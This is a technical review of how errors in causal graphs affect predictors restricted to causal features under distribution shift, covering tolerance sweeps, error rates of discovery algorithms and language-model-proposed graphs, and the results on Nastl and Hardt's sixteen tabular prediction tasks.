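*Iterative Identification Closure* (2026) uses 500 random graphs of six variables to test a method for deciding which causal effects can be determined from the data. With 30% of the directed edges missing, 99.1% of the effects that the method accepts are also acceptable under the correct graph, and with 30% extra edges, 98.9% are. Leaving out only 10% of the hidden common causes does more damage, lowering the figure to 96.5%, and the method then accepts more effects than it does with the correct graph. A tolerance sweep should therefore include omitted hidden common causes as well as edge errors.

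In some applications, graph errors barely matter. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) estimates how image corruptions affect the accuracy of image classifiers, and errors in its graphs add less than 1% to the error of those estimates.

### One wrong edge in a lung cancer model

The two models in Pichler and Hartig's lung cancer simulation differ by one wrong edge, although the simulation was not designed to corrupt a graph. The causal model uses smoking and diet. The all-feature model adds lung volume, as a causal model would if its graph wrongly included lung volume as a cause. It predicted slightly better than the causal model without a shift, but worse in the simulated trial.

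The trial changed lung volume, and its financial support for patients also removed the correlation between smoking and diet. Losing that correlation does little harm to a model that has learned their separate effects. But random forests had assigned some of the effect of one to the other, so they estimated the causal effects less accurately than boosted trees and neural networks did. Even so, the random forest with all three features had a lower error in the trial than the other two all-feature models. Pichler and Hartig think the misassigned effect probably offset the bias from lung volume by chance. A sweep should therefore use more than one learning method and repeat the simulation with different coefficients.

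The simulation covers only two points on the scale of shift strength, no shift and one trial. *I-SPEC* (2020) covers the points in between, but only with a correct graph. It fits three linear models to data from two simulated environments, then tests them while varying how strongly an unmeasured common cause affects one of the features. The all-feature model has the lowest error under small shifts, but its error soon rises far above that of the two models designed to be stable, whose error stays level. A tolerance sweep would repeat this test for many corrupted graphs.

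### How to run a tolerance sweep

The sweep needs a dataset with a known graph, which in practice means simulating at least part of the data. Kyono, Bica and colleagues (2021), in *Selecting Treatment Effects Models for Domain Adaptation Using Causal Knowledge*, show one way to keep it realistic. They took the records of real COVID-19 patients, used an algorithm to build a graph, and simulated the outcomes from that graph. A sweep would also have to simulate the effects of the outcome, since those are the features that a reversed edge brings in. The procedure is then:

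1. Choose a graph with several parents and several children of the target, and fit or choose an equation for each variable. Generate a training set and a separate validation set.
2. Corrupt only the edges at the target, because other edges do not affect the parent list. Drop parents to represent missing edges, and add children to represent reversed ones. Add irrelevant variables as a separate type of error.
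3. Fit a parent-only model to each corrupted list. Fit the all-feature model once per training set, because it does not depend on the graph. Use the same learning method for both.
4. Generate test sets with shifts of increasing strength. Shift the children, the parents and the target in separate runs, and shift the children both independently and together. The fitted models stay the same throughout.
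5. For each list, find the shift at which the two models have equal error. Plot this break-even shift against the number of errors, with a separate line for each type, and mark the lists for which the all-feature model always predicts better.
6. Delete some of the parents from the data altogether, refit both models, and repeat. This separates unmeasured parents from missing edges.

Five parents and three children give 2⁸ = 256 possible feature lists, few enough for a modeller to fit a model on each. Weighting each list's results by its probability then gives the expected result for any assumed rate of graph errors. The list that includes every parent and child also provides a check on the code, because its model's prediction errors must match those of an all-feature model fitted on the same eight features.

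The choice of shift matters as much as the choice of graph. Kyono, Bica and colleagues moved the average of at least one direct or indirect cause of the outcome by between 1 and 10. In the baseline model, a parent-only predictor never predicts as well as the all-feature model under such a shift, even with a correct graph. Kyono and van der Schaar shifted variables at random, and averaging over such shifts would obscure the crossover points that the sweep is meant to find.

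### What the sweep would show in a simple case

For linear models with unlimited data, the formulas for missing and wrong edges give the result without a simulation. Take five equally important parents and three children that all shift by the same offset t. The table gives the value of t² above which the parent-only model predicts better than the all-feature model:

| Missing parents | No children admitted | One child admitted | Two children admitted |
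|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.78 | 1.20 | 2.05 |
| 2 | 2.22 | 1.73 | Never |
| 3 | 2.67 | 2.45 | Never |
| 4 | 3.11 | 3.53 | Never |

At t² = 2, the causal-feature model tolerates one missing parent if the graph has no wrong edges, and two if the graph wrongly includes one child. With two children included, it tolerates none. If two parents are also missing, it puts as much total weight on its two children as the all-feature model puts on three, so a stronger shift no longer helps it relative to the all-feature model. A single line on a plot could not show this, so the sweep should include combinations of errors.

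Now suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that whoever builds the graph misses each edge at the target with probability 0.10 and reverses it with probability 0.05. The share of these graphs whose parent-only model beats the all-feature model depends strongly on the shift:

| Shared offset, t² | Share of graphs that beat the all-feature model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 1.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 4 | More than 99% |

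At t² = 1, even a predictor using the correct graph does worse than the all-feature model, and the 6% are graphs that include every parent and one or two children. Beyond t² = 2, graph errors at this rate hardly matter.

They matter more if each child gains its own independent noise. The share is then 38% at a noise variance of 5 and 83% at a variance of 8. It can't exceed 86%, because the other 14% of graphs wrongly include at least one child, and none of those beats the all-feature model under independent noise.

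### The effect of sample size

With limited data, the all-feature model has more coefficients to estimate, so its error rises more than the parent-only model's. Suppose the dataset for the baseline model has five parents, one child and 44 irrelevant features, and both models use least squares without a penalty. The break-even noise variances are:

| Training cases | All-feature error, training domain | Break-even δ², correct graph | Break-even δ², two parents missing |
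|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.17 | 2.10 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 1.42 | 3.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 1.91 | 3.91 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

With 100 cases, a parent-only model with a correct graph beats the all-feature model under almost any added noise, and a graph that misses two parents does about as well as a correct one would with unlimited data. This is mainly because using fewer features reduces estimation error, which any short list of useful features would do, whether or not they are causes. A sweep on a small sample should therefore include a third model that chooses its features by their accuracy in the training domain, such as a lasso. If the lasso also beats the all-feature model after the shift, at least part of the parent-only model's advantage may come from having fewer features.

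Penalties reduce the estimation error but introduce bias. Pichler and Hartig simulated 100 weakly correlated features with 50, 100 and 600 cases. All the machine-learning methods gave more biased estimates of a feature's effect with fewer cases. Random forests had the largest bias, while neural networks and the elastic net had the smallest. The best settings for estimating effects also differed from the best settings for prediction. In a tolerance sweep, both models should use the settings that predict best on held-out cases from the training domain, because a modeller without labels from the new domain would have to choose them this way.

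## How many errors real graphs contain

Real graphs contain far more errors than the 15% per edge assumed in the earlier examples. In recent tests, algorithms that built graphs from data missed about two of every five parents, as did small language models that built graphs from descriptions of the variables. On most of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, the algorithms found no parents.

### Graphs built from data

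Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, ran three standard algorithms on clean samples of 10,000 cases from each of 26 published networks with 8 to 70 variables, then merged the results into one graph per network. On average, these graphs contained 80% of the true edges, and 77% of those pointed the right way. If the same rates hold for edges at the target, a true parent is listed as a parent with probability 0.80 × 0.77 ≈ 0.62, and a child is wrongly listed as a parent with probability 0.80 × 0.23 ≈ 0.18.

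*FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) compared 19 methods for inferring causal graphs on 14 datasets, some real and some partly simulated. It scored each graph by F1, which combines precision (the share of the graph's edges that are true) with recall (the share of true edges that the graph contains). A perfect graph scores 1. The paper's own neural network had the highest average, 0.53, and the best older method averaged 0.52.

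One of the datasets has 7,466 measurements of 11 signalling proteins, and its reference graph has 17 edges. The PC algorithm, a classic method for building graphs from data, got nine of these right, reversed two and missed six. It also added 13 edges between proteins that the reference graph leaves unconnected, about a third of all such pairs. If the reference graph is correct, a true parent had only a 9/17 (53%) chance of being listed as one.

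### Why simulated data can flatter an algorithm

In many simulations, each variable is the sum of its causes plus its own noise, so variance grows from causes to effects. Blöbaum and colleagues call this pattern var-sortability. The baseline model with five parents has it, since each parent has variance 1, the target has variance 2.25 and the child has variance 3.25. An algorithm could sort the variables by variance, regress the target on those with smaller variance, and recover exactly the right parents without any other evidence about causal direction.

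In real data, variances depend on the units. Recording blood pressure in kilopascals instead of millimetres of mercury divides its variance by about 56 without changing its causes. If the child in the baseline model were recorded in units twice as large, its variance would fall to 0.81, below that of the parents, and the same procedure would list it as a parent of the target. Putting every variable on the same scale removes the clue, and Blöbaum and colleagues scale their own network's inputs this way.

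Simulated data can be too easy for reasons other than variance. The 14 datasets include a nonlinear simulated version of the protein network with 1,000 cases. All 19 methods scored higher on it than on the 7,466 real measurements. SCORE, a method that assumes additive Gaussian noise, dropped the most, from 0.94 to 0.32. The network that Blöbaum and colleagues trained fell from 0.79 to 0.46.

Neural networks trained on simulated graphs have a further advantage if the test data come from a similar simulator. *CauScale* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average precision of 99.6% on simulated data like the network's training data and 84.4% on other simulated data. On the 14 datasets, the same network had an average F1 of 0.37. Average precision and F1 are not comparable, but the high figures are little help in predicting how the method would do on a hospital's records.

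### What the algorithms found in Nastl and Hardt's data

Nastl and Hardt ran three algorithms on their prediction tasks. Invariant causal prediction needs several large training domains and a manageable number of features, so they could apply it to only six tasks, and it returned parents in one of them. PC returned parents in 4 of 14 tasks. FCI, a variant of PC that allows for hidden common causes, returned them in 1 of 14.

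| Task | Algorithm | Features named as parents | Nastl and Hardt's own label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | PC and FCI | High blood pressure | Effect |
| Unemployment | PC | Occupation | Arguable cause |
| | | Worked last week | Effect |
| Unemployment | Invariant causal prediction | Worked last week | Effect |
| | | Relationship to head of household | Neither |
| Income | PC | Age | Cause |
| | | Occupation, hours worked per week | Arguable causes |
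| | | Insurance through an employer | Neither |
| Food stamps | PC | Presence and age of children | Arguable cause |
| | | Public health coverage | Neither |

In four of the other five tasks, invariant causal prediction rejected every set of features as unstable. In the fifth, on voting, it found no causal predictors.

PC and FCI found only one parent of diabetes, high blood pressure, and that edge is probably reversed. If so, a model built on either graph would use one effect of diabetes and none of its causes. In the linear example with five parents and three children, a model like this beats the all-feature model only if the children share an offset with t² above 5.3, compared with 1.33 for a model built on the correct graph. If each child gains independent noise instead, it never beats the all-feature model.

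Of the nine features PC selected, one is a clear cause by Nastl and Hardt's labels, four are arguable causes, two are effects and two are neither. Those labels mark 122 features as clear causes across the 14 tasks, so PC missed 121. That count overstates PC's errors because some of the 122 probably affect the target only through other features, and a correct graph would not connect those directly to it. PC also leaves an edge undirected when the data don't determine its direction, so a target with an empty parent list may still have edges.

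The mixture of data types may partly explain the short lists. The tests that PC and FCI rely on are designed for a single type, so Nastl and Hardt sorted every continuous variable into five bins, which discards information. A shortage of data does not explain the short lists, at least for income and unemployment, where the algorithms had more than 120,000 cases each.

They also tried two newer methods, SCORE and DAS, on random samples of 1,000 cases from three tasks. SCORE failed to finish on any of them. DAS found no causes of diabetes or income, and the only cause of unemployment it found was being born in South Dakota.

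### Small clinical datasets

Hospital data are often much scarcer. In *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026), Li, Al Jorf and colleagues checked three statistical tests that accept missing values, using samples of 250 cases from known networks of discrete variables. Even with no values missing, the tests detected at most 30% of the real dependencies. Algorithms like PC delete an edge as soon as one test fails to find a dependence, so at that rate they would keep at most about 1.5 of every five parents on average.

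The same paper applied two of the tests to six groups of patients with spinal cord injuries, to find what affects length of stay. With one test, length of stay had no connections in five of the six groups. Filling in the missing values and pooling the patients gave three causes: age, albumin and haemoglobin. Neither of the two datasets alone gave all three on the same shared variables. When the analysis also included each dataset's other variables, the edges from these causes to length of stay appeared in at most 17% of resampled versions of the data. Nobody knows the true graph, so the three causes could be right, but the list depends heavily on which patients and variables are included.

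As a simple guard against reversed edges, the researchers specified when each variable was recorded, so the algorithm could not list something measured at discharge as a cause of something measured at admission. A single survey, such as the one on diabetes, has no such time order.

### Graphs proposed by language models

A language model can propose a graph from what it has learned about the subject, without seeing any data. Kitson and Constantinou asked three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini) about the same 26 networks and merged their answers. The merged graphs contained only 60% of the true edges, compared with 80% for the algorithms, but 96% of those edges pointed the right way.

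The 96% may be too favourable. Kitson and Constantinou gave the variables new names and descriptions to stop the models from reproducing memorised networks. But they showed the true network to the larger model that wrote them, Claude Opus 4.6, and they acknowledge that the descriptions may contain causal hints.

Many of the false edges should do little harm to a parent-only model. Only 7% of them were true edges in reverse, while 31% skipped a step, connecting a cause directly to something it affects only through another variable. When such an edge points to the target, it only adds an ancestor to the model's features. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that a language model might reasonably link a kinked breathing tube to a pulmonary shunt, although the patient-monitoring network it tested has no causal relation between them. The paper's language model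 was right about whether an edge exists only 52% of the time on this network and 44% on another, but it did better on direction in every network tested.

Larger and newer models find more of the true edges, but their precision varies widely. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), the open model Gemma 4 31B found 90% of the true edges in one benchmark, and 71% of the edges it proposed were true. In another benchmark it found 81%, but only 26% of the edges it proposed were true. In *MaSCoD* (2026), several GPT-5.4 agents working together on a graph found 94% of the true edges in one dataset, and their F1 of 0.71 implies that about 57% of the edges they proposed were true. This was one of the method's two best results. In four of the six comparisons, another method found at least as many true edges with fewer false ones.

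*Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026) used real data on pregnancies and treated a network drawn by experts as the true graph. Language models, including GPT-5.2, again found more of the true edges than algorithms did but also added more false ones. Using the data to correct a language model's graph removed so many true edges that the number of wrong causal conclusions rose by 138%.

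### Graphs drawn by experts

These comparisons mostly treat an expert's graph as the truth, but there is little evidence on how often experts are right, or even how often they agree. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, asked 20 people to judge the causal relations in a lung disease network with eight edges. Some participants were confident about nearly everything, while others' confidence varied a lot from question to question. They broadly agreed on some questions but not on others, which shows disagreement but doesn't measure how often they were wrong.

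*InsightFlow* (2026) had pairs of people draw causal graphs from the same 46 therapy sessions. The similarity between two people's graphs ranged from 0.37 to 0.53, and a language model's graphs scored 0.38 to 0.46 against the human ones. The measure compares the overall shape of two graphs, so two people could get a high score while disagreeing about every cause. For a parent-only model, it would be more useful to know how often two experts name the same parents for one target.

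### Expected errors for five parents and three children

Three of these results give separate rates for missing and reversed edges, which is enough to calculate the expected number of errors in a parent list if errors are independent and equally likely at every edge. The calculation ignores edges wrongly added from unrelated variables.

| Source of the graph | Parents missing, of 5 | Children listed as parents, of 3 | List exactly right |
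|---|---|---|---|
| Rates assumed in the earlier examples | 0.75 | 0.15 | 38% |
| Algorithms, clean simulated data | 1.9 | 0.55 | 5% |
| Small language models, same networks | 2.1 | 0.07 | 6% |
| PC, real protein data | 2.4 | 0.35 | 3% |

An exact list is unlikely from any of these sources, but a parent-only model doesn't need one. With the linear formulas used earlier, the share of graphs that beat the all-feature model is:

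| Source of the graph | Shared offset, t² = 2 | Shared offset, t² = 4 | Independent noise, δ² = 8 | Independent noise, δ² = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates assumed earlier | 85% | Over 99% | 83% | 86% |
| Algorithms | 47% | 94% | 39% | 54% |
| Small language models | 32% | Over 99% | 60% | 93% |
| PC, protein data | 31% | 96% | 38% | 69% |

At a shift of t² = 2, the parent-only model would comfortably outperform the all-feature model if the graph were correct, but at all three measured error rates it is more likely than not to predict worse. At t² = 4, nearly every graph is accurate enough for the parent-only model to predict better.

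Under independent noise, the language models' graphs do better than the algorithms' graphs even though they miss slightly more parents. They list a child as a parent less often, and one such error is enough to make the causal-feature predictor worse than the all-feature model. Under a weak shared offset, the algorithms' graphs do better because a wrongly listed child can then improve prediction.

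The figures may overstate the harm from missing parents, because algorithms presumably miss weak edges more often than strong ones, and missing a weak parent reduces accuracy only slightly. In other respects, they probably overstate how well the algorithms perform, because the 80% and 77% come from clean data with no hidden causes.

Kitson and Constantinou also averaged the two kinds of graph. In 22 of the 26 networks, the averaged graph had a higher F1 than the better of the two. The averaged graphs contained 82% of the true edges and corrected the direction of two-thirds of the edges that the algorithms had reversed or left in doubt. If the averaged graphs' edge directions were as accurate as the language models', a list of parents would miss 1.1 of the five parents and include 0.1 of the three children. The parent-only model would then beat the all-feature model in 73% of cases at t² =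 2 and in 84% at δ² = 8.

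## What tabular datasets with natural shifts show

In the 16 real prediction tasks that Nastl and Hardt studied, models restricted to likely causes never predicted measurably better in a new domain than models that used every feature. Because the causal models had no advantage, the results cannot show how many graph errors would eliminate one. Nastl and Hardt also tried more than 7,000 altered lists of causes, which show whether a different list would have changed the ranking. Some of these lists beat the full set of features, but only in one task and only by leaving out a feature that is almost certainly a cause.

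### The 16 tasks

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a collection of 15 tasks that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) describe in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They chose public, real-world datasets with at least 1,000 observations, several types of feature and a yes-or-no target, and required that well-tuned standard models differ in accuracy between the training domain and the new one. The other two tasks, on health-care use and household poverty, come from US government surveys.

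| Task | New domain | Features | Clear causes | Clear and arguable causes | Effects | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | East South Central states | 28 | 12 | 25 | – | 2.4 |
| Income | New England | 23 | 4 | 15 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Public health coverage | People with a disability | 19 | 8 | 16 | – | 14.5 |
| Unemployment | No high school diploma | 26 | 11 | 21 | 3 | 1.3 |
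| Voting | The South | 54 | 8 | 36 | – | 2.6 |
| Diabetes | Non-white respondents | 25 | 4 | 17 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Hypertension | Overweight or obese people | 18 | 5 | 14 | 2 | 4.4 |
| College completion | Other types of college | 118 | 11 | 34 | – | 11.2 |
| ASSISTments | Ten new schools | 15 | 9 | 13 | – | 34.5 |
| Length of intensive care | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 5 | 1,445 | – | 3.4 |
| Hospital mortality | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 5 | 1,445 | – | 6.3 |
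| Hospital readmission | Emergency-room admissions | 46 | 5 | 42 | – | 5.9 |
| Childhood lead | Poorer households | 7 | 5 | 6 | – | 5.1 |
| Sepsis | After 47 hours in intensive care | 40 | 5 | 39 | – | 6.1 |
| Health-care use | Privately insured people | 218 | 20 | 129 | – | Not in TableShift |
| Poverty | Non-citizens | 54 | 15 | 43 | 6 | Not in TableShift |

Gardner and colleagues tuned two tree methods, XGBoost and LightGBM, and fitted them on all the features. The last column shows how much accuracy the better of the two lost in the new domain. The largest loss is for ASSISTments, an online learning tool, where the task is to predict whether a student solves a problem on the first attempt. The loss for voting has a standard error of 1.6 points, so it could be due to chance.

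### What the causal labels mean

Nastl and Hardt call a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. Their arguably causal list adds features that affect the target but may also be affected by it, and features whose effect on the target is plausible but uncertain. A feature is anti-causal if the target almost certainly affects it and it is hard to argue that it affects the target. They based the labels on published research, government sources and advice from an intensive care doctor. They examined the shifts in detail only after choosing the features and running the experiments, so what they found about the shifts could not have influenced the labels.

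Neither list is the same as the target's parents. For income, the clear causes are age, sex, race and place of birth. Education, occupation and working hours are only arguable causes, because people need money to pay for college, and those with other income may choose to work less. The list of clear causes therefore leaves out the features that most directly determine pay and includes some, such as place of birth, that probably affect pay largely through those missing features.

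In the median task, the clear causes make up 17% of the features, and the clear and arguable causes together make up 79%. A model built on only the clear causes resembles one built on a graph with many missing edges. Adding the arguable causes should leave far fewer edges missing, but it probably brings in some effects of the target. Nobody knows the target's true parents, so the number of errors in either set is unknown.

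### How the comparison worked

For each list of features, Nastl and Hardt trained boosted trees, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed to handle changes between domains. Eight tasks had enough training domains for all 23 methods, and the other eight used 12 of them. They tuned each method over 50 trials, judging settings by accuracy on held-out cases from the training domain. In total, they trained 42,000 models for the main comparison.

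For each list, Nastl and Hardt then kept the methods that no other method beat on accuracy in both domains. This step used test results from the new domain, so the best accuracy for each list is somewhat optimistic. The all-feature list also had a small advantage because they added the best result from Gardner and colleagues, who trained their models on all the features. This advantage is unlikely to explain the same result in 16 tasks, but it could matter where the lists differ by a fraction of a percentage point.

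### All features did best

In all 16 tasks, the all-feature models had the highest accuracy in both the training domain and the new one, up to error bars. No causal list was measurably better, but the all-feature lead may not have been measurable in every task. The longer list of causes also did at least as well as the list of clear causes in all 16 tasks, up to error bars.

The causal models also did not hold their accuracy better. In seven tasks, the all-feature models lost significantly less accuracy between domains than models built on the clear causes. The causal model lost significantly less only for hospital mortality, where it predicted that every patient would survive. In 15 tasks, the accuracy lost by the all-feature models was indistinguishable from that lost by models built on the longer list of causes. In the break-even condition, the extra degradation G was about zero, so the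 all-feature model kept whatever lead L it had in the training domain.

That lead was probably small in many tasks. In Reddy and colleagues' averages for XGBoost, the full set led the longer list by only 0.3 percentage points in new domains.

Nastl and Hardt plot accuracies, and the range differs greatly between tasks. For income, accuracy in the new domain ranges from about 60% when always predicting the most common outcome to about 80% with all the features. For diabetes, every feature list scores between roughly 82.5% and 83.5%, including a list with no features. Diabetes counts as one of the 16 wins for all features, but the gain in accuracy is at most about one percentage point.

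### Models that predict the same outcome for everyone

In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models built on clear causes essentially predicted the most common outcome for everyone. The clear causes were therefore weak predictors in those tasks, but this is little evidence of whether their relation to the target was stable.

In the diabetes survey's training domain, about one respondent in eight has diabetes, so the odds are 1 to 7. Suppose someone's education and smoking history quadruple those odds. Their risk is then 4/11, or 36%. That is almost three times the average but still below 50%, so the model predicts no diabetes. It predicts the same for everyone else, so even if it has learned a useful relation that holds in every domain, its accuracy is the same as if it had learned nothing.

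Nastl and Hardt's findings held when they repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy among people with the outcome and the accuracy among people without it. However, balanced accuracy uses the same yes-or-no predictions, so it has the same limitation. For diabetes, even the all-feature models score only about 55%, compared with 50% for always predicting no diabetes. The squared error of the predicted probabilities would be more informative and easier to compare with the break-even formulas, which use squared error.

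### Adding effects of the target

Five tasks have features labelled as effects: income, unemployment, diabetes, hypertension and poverty. Models using only these features did no better than always guessing the most common outcome in the training domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding these features to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks, which Nastl and Hardt call astounding.

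The 50% threshold could explain part of the result. If high blood pressure is purely an effect of diabetes, it multiplies the odds of diabetes by the same factor whatever a person's education and smoking history. Suppose that factor is also four. High blood pressure alone then gives a risk of 36%, the same as the causes alone, so a model that uses only one or the other predicts no diabetes. Together they multiply the odds by 16, which raises the risk to 70%, so a model that uses both predicts diabetes.

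Effects can also add less error when the causes are in the model. In the baseline model with five parents, least squares puts a weight of 0.69 on the child if it is the only feature, but 0.5 if the parents are included. An offset of one in the child then adds 0.25 to the squared error instead of 0.48.

In these five tasks, a graph that reversed the edges to all the labelled effects would therefore have produced a better predictor than one that left them out. The test does not show what would happen if only some of those edges were reversed. In the earlier example with three children and independent noise, using one child as a feature could be worse than using all three.

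### Changing one feature at a time

Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mislabelling a single feature could have hidden an advantage for causal features. In 132 tests they removed one feature from a list of clear causes, and in 60 tests they added one feature to a list of clear and arguable causes. Each test used the full set of methods and 50 tuning trials per method. Only one shortened list, in ASSISTments, gave better predictions in the new domain than all the features. Adding a feature left accuracy about the same or improved it.

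This is the closest that real data come to a test of tolerance, but the feature lists it starts from already predict worse than the full set. Removing a feature could reverse that ranking only if the feature was making predictions much worse. The list of clear causes more likely predicts worse because it lacks several of the target's parents, and no test added a feature to that list alone.

Correcting one error may also not reveal an advantage that correcting two would. In the linear example with five equal parents and three children, all shifted by the same offset, with t² = 2, a model missing three parents predicts worse than the all-feature model because it breaks even only at t² = 2.67. Restoring one parent lowers the break-even point to 2.22, still above 2. Restoring a second lowers it to 1.78, and the parent-only model then predicts better. A researcher who tested each correction separately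 would wrongly conclude that labelling mistakes did not matter.

Moving from the clear causes to the longer list adds many features at once, including possible effects as well as missing parents. In the same linear example, a list with every parent and one of the three children beats the full set once t² exceeds 0.8. The longer list did not measurably beat the full set in any task, though it might be expected to resemble the list in that example. Either it still lacks important parents, or the features it excludes did not shift in a way that hurt the all-feature model enough.

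### Features that helped without being labelled causes

In a separate set of tests, Nastl and Hardt started from all the features and removed one effect or non-causal feature at a time. They did this 234 times across 14 tasks, with four methods and ten tuning trials each. Removing some of the non-causal features significantly lowered accuracy in the new domain:

| Task | Non-causal features whose removal hurt |
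|---|---|
| Food stamps | Relationship to the head of household |
| Income | Relationship to the head of household, marital status, two types of insurance, survey year |
| Public health coverage | State, survey year |
| Voting | Party preferences and opinions on political issues |
| Hypertension | State |
| Sepsis | Hospital |

Nastl and Hardt suggest that state and survey year carry information about economic conditions, and that different hospitals serve patients with different risks of sepsis. If so, these features are proxies for unmeasured parents.

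Some may be parents that the labels missed. The public coverage task concerns people with low incomes, and each state sets its own income limits for Medicaid within federal rules, so a person's state probably directly affects whether they have public coverage. If it does, both causal lists for this task lack an important parent, and part of the all-feature model's lead comes from that error.

For sepsis, the longer list of causes contains every feature except the hospital. Comparing that list with the full set therefore tests only the effect of leaving out the hospital, and it provides almost no evidence about causal selection in general.

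### Five hundred random lists

To test larger changes, Nastl and Hardt drew 500 random lists of features for each of 14 tasks. They left out the two intensive-care tasks with 7,491 features, where 500 lists would be a negligible sample. They used the four methods with the highest average accuracy in new domains, again with ten tuning trials instead of 50. Except on ASSISTments, no random list beat the full feature set in either domain.

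That makes it unlikely that a large share of possible lists would predict better than all the features. It is weaker evidence about the best lists, because the income task's 23 features allow about 8.4 million lists. If every feature has an even chance of being included, a random list has a 1/256 chance of including five particular parents and excluding three particular effects, so about two of 500 lists would do so. With ten parents and three effects, the probability falls to 1/8,192, and the chance that any of the 500 lists would qualify is only 6%.

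Random lists also contain more errors than most real graphs. On average, they would miss half of the parents and include half of the effects. With five parents and three effects, they would miss 2.5 parents and wrongly include 1.5 effects, compared with 2.4 and 0.35 at the PC algorithm's error rates on the protein data. Even if random lists predict worse than the full feature set, a list with one or two errors could still predict better.

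A more informative test would start from the longer list of causes and change two or more features at a time, at the error rates measured for algorithms and language models. The true graph would still be unknown, but the test would show how quickly accuracy in the new domain changes as errors accumulate. The all-feature model should get the same reduced number of tuning trials as the other models, since otherwise the comparison slightly favours it.

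### Why leaving out a cause helped in ASSISTments

The ASSISTments models were trained on data from about 700 schools and tested on ten others. One feature records the skill that a problem requires, such as rounding. Nastl and Hardt label it a clear cause, since some skills are harder than others. But the shortened causal list that beat the full set lacked this feature, as did every random list that beat the full set. In the plots, the gain in accuracy at the new schools is more than ten percentage points.

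Leaving out the skill was probably not enough by itself to make a list succeed. If each feature had an even chance of inclusion, about 250 of the 500 random lists lacked it, yet Nastl and Hardt describe the successful lists as a few outliers. Those lists presumably also kept other features that predict well.

The large difference in the mix of skills between the training schools and the new ones doesn't by itself explain why dropping the feature helped. Suppose a parent is independent of the other features and has a true coefficient of 0.5. Dropping it sets its coefficient to zero, which is off by 0.5. Keeping it is worse only if the fitted coefficient is off by more than that, which means it is negative or above 1. This is true however far the parent shifts, because the shift multiplies both errors equally. The models must therefore have learned something about skills that was badly wrong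 at the new schools.

Nastl and Hardt leave the cause open. The new schools may have used skills that were rare in the training data, so the models had to extrapolate. Or the skill may have been a proxy for something unmeasured, such as the students' age or ability. If the training schools gave problems on a certain skill mostly to strong students, a model would learn that those problems are easy and would predict poorly at a school that gave them to everyone.

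In this task, a graph with a missing edge would have given a better predictor than either the longer list of causes or the full set. A missing edge can therefore reduce error in a new domain. The linear formulas for omitted parents rule out such a reduction because they assume that the fitted relation between each included parent and the target stays correct. As Nastl and Hardt point out, the result does not support causal selection, because the feature to remove was one of the best examples of a cause.

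Some of the other labels in this task are doubtful. The nine features labelled clear causes include the number of attempts a student made and the number of hints. A student who answers correctly at the first attempt has no reason to try again, so the number of attempts looks more like an effect of the target than a cause. If it is, the "causal" models for ASSISTments were built on a graph with at least one reversed edge.

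### Methods that look for stable relations

Some methods search several training domains for relations that stay the same, instead of relying on expert labels. Nastl and Hardt tested five of them on the eight tasks with enough domains. The best known, invariant risk minimization, looks for a way to combine the features so that the same classifier works best in every training domain. These methods receive all the features and do not need a causal graph.

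None of the methods beat standard models trained on the longer list of causes in any of the eight tasks. Their accuracy mostly fell between that of models trained on the clear causes and that of models trained on the longer list. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found features similar to those in their own lists, or may simply have predicted poorly. Accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right.

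*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) checks more directly whether a method finds causes. It adapts the set covering machine, which predicts from a short combination of yes-or-no rules, to look for rules that hold in more than one domain. On six TableShift datasets, it counts how many of the features a method chooses are on Nastl and Hardt's list of causes. When each method chose ten features, the adapted method found more causes than the ordinary one on four datasets and about as many on another. The adapted method did better than random selection on four datasets, and the ordinary method did so on two.

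This is evidence that looking for stable rules can bring a parent list closer to the expert labels, but not that it improves prediction. The method used both the original domain and the new one to find stable rules, so no unseen domain was left for testing. Even if the parent list matched the expert list perfectly, Nastl and Hardt's results show that a model using it would predict no better on these tasks than one using all features.

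### Accuracy at home and in the new domain

Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods on the 15 TableShift tasks, using all features. No method consistently beat standard ones such as boosted trees. Some methods designed for robustness lost less accuracy between domains but were also less accurate in the training domain. Parent-only models have the same trade-off, and here too the smaller loss between domains was not enough to make these methods consistently better.

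Across all tasks and methods, accuracy in the new domain rose with accuracy in the training domain, with a correlation of 0.81. Training-domain accuracy and the change in how common the outcome was together explained 99.3% of the variation in new-domain accuracy. Much of that variation is between tasks, because some are far harder than others. If new-domain accuracies have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the unexplained 0.7% of the variance leaves a typical error of about one point. In the diabetes task, that is as large as the difference between using every feature and using none. A modeller therefore can't rely on the trend to tell which of two closely matched feature lists will do better in a particular new domain.

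Neither Gardner and colleagues nor Nastl and Hardt included a tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained on many tables and then applied to new ones. Such a model might use a large set of features more efficiently, which would raise all-feature accuracy when data are scarce. It might also predict better from a short list of causes, so its effect on the comparison is uncertain.

Nastl and Hardt offer a simple explanation for why the model that predicts best in the training domain often predicts best in new domains too. Suppose the new domain contains the same kinds of people in different proportions. If 60% of people with certain features have the outcome in both domains, then predicting the outcome is the best guess for them in both, however many such people there are. A model whose predictions are close to the best possible from all the features in one domain will then also be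 close in the other, and leaving out an informative feature can only make predictions worse.

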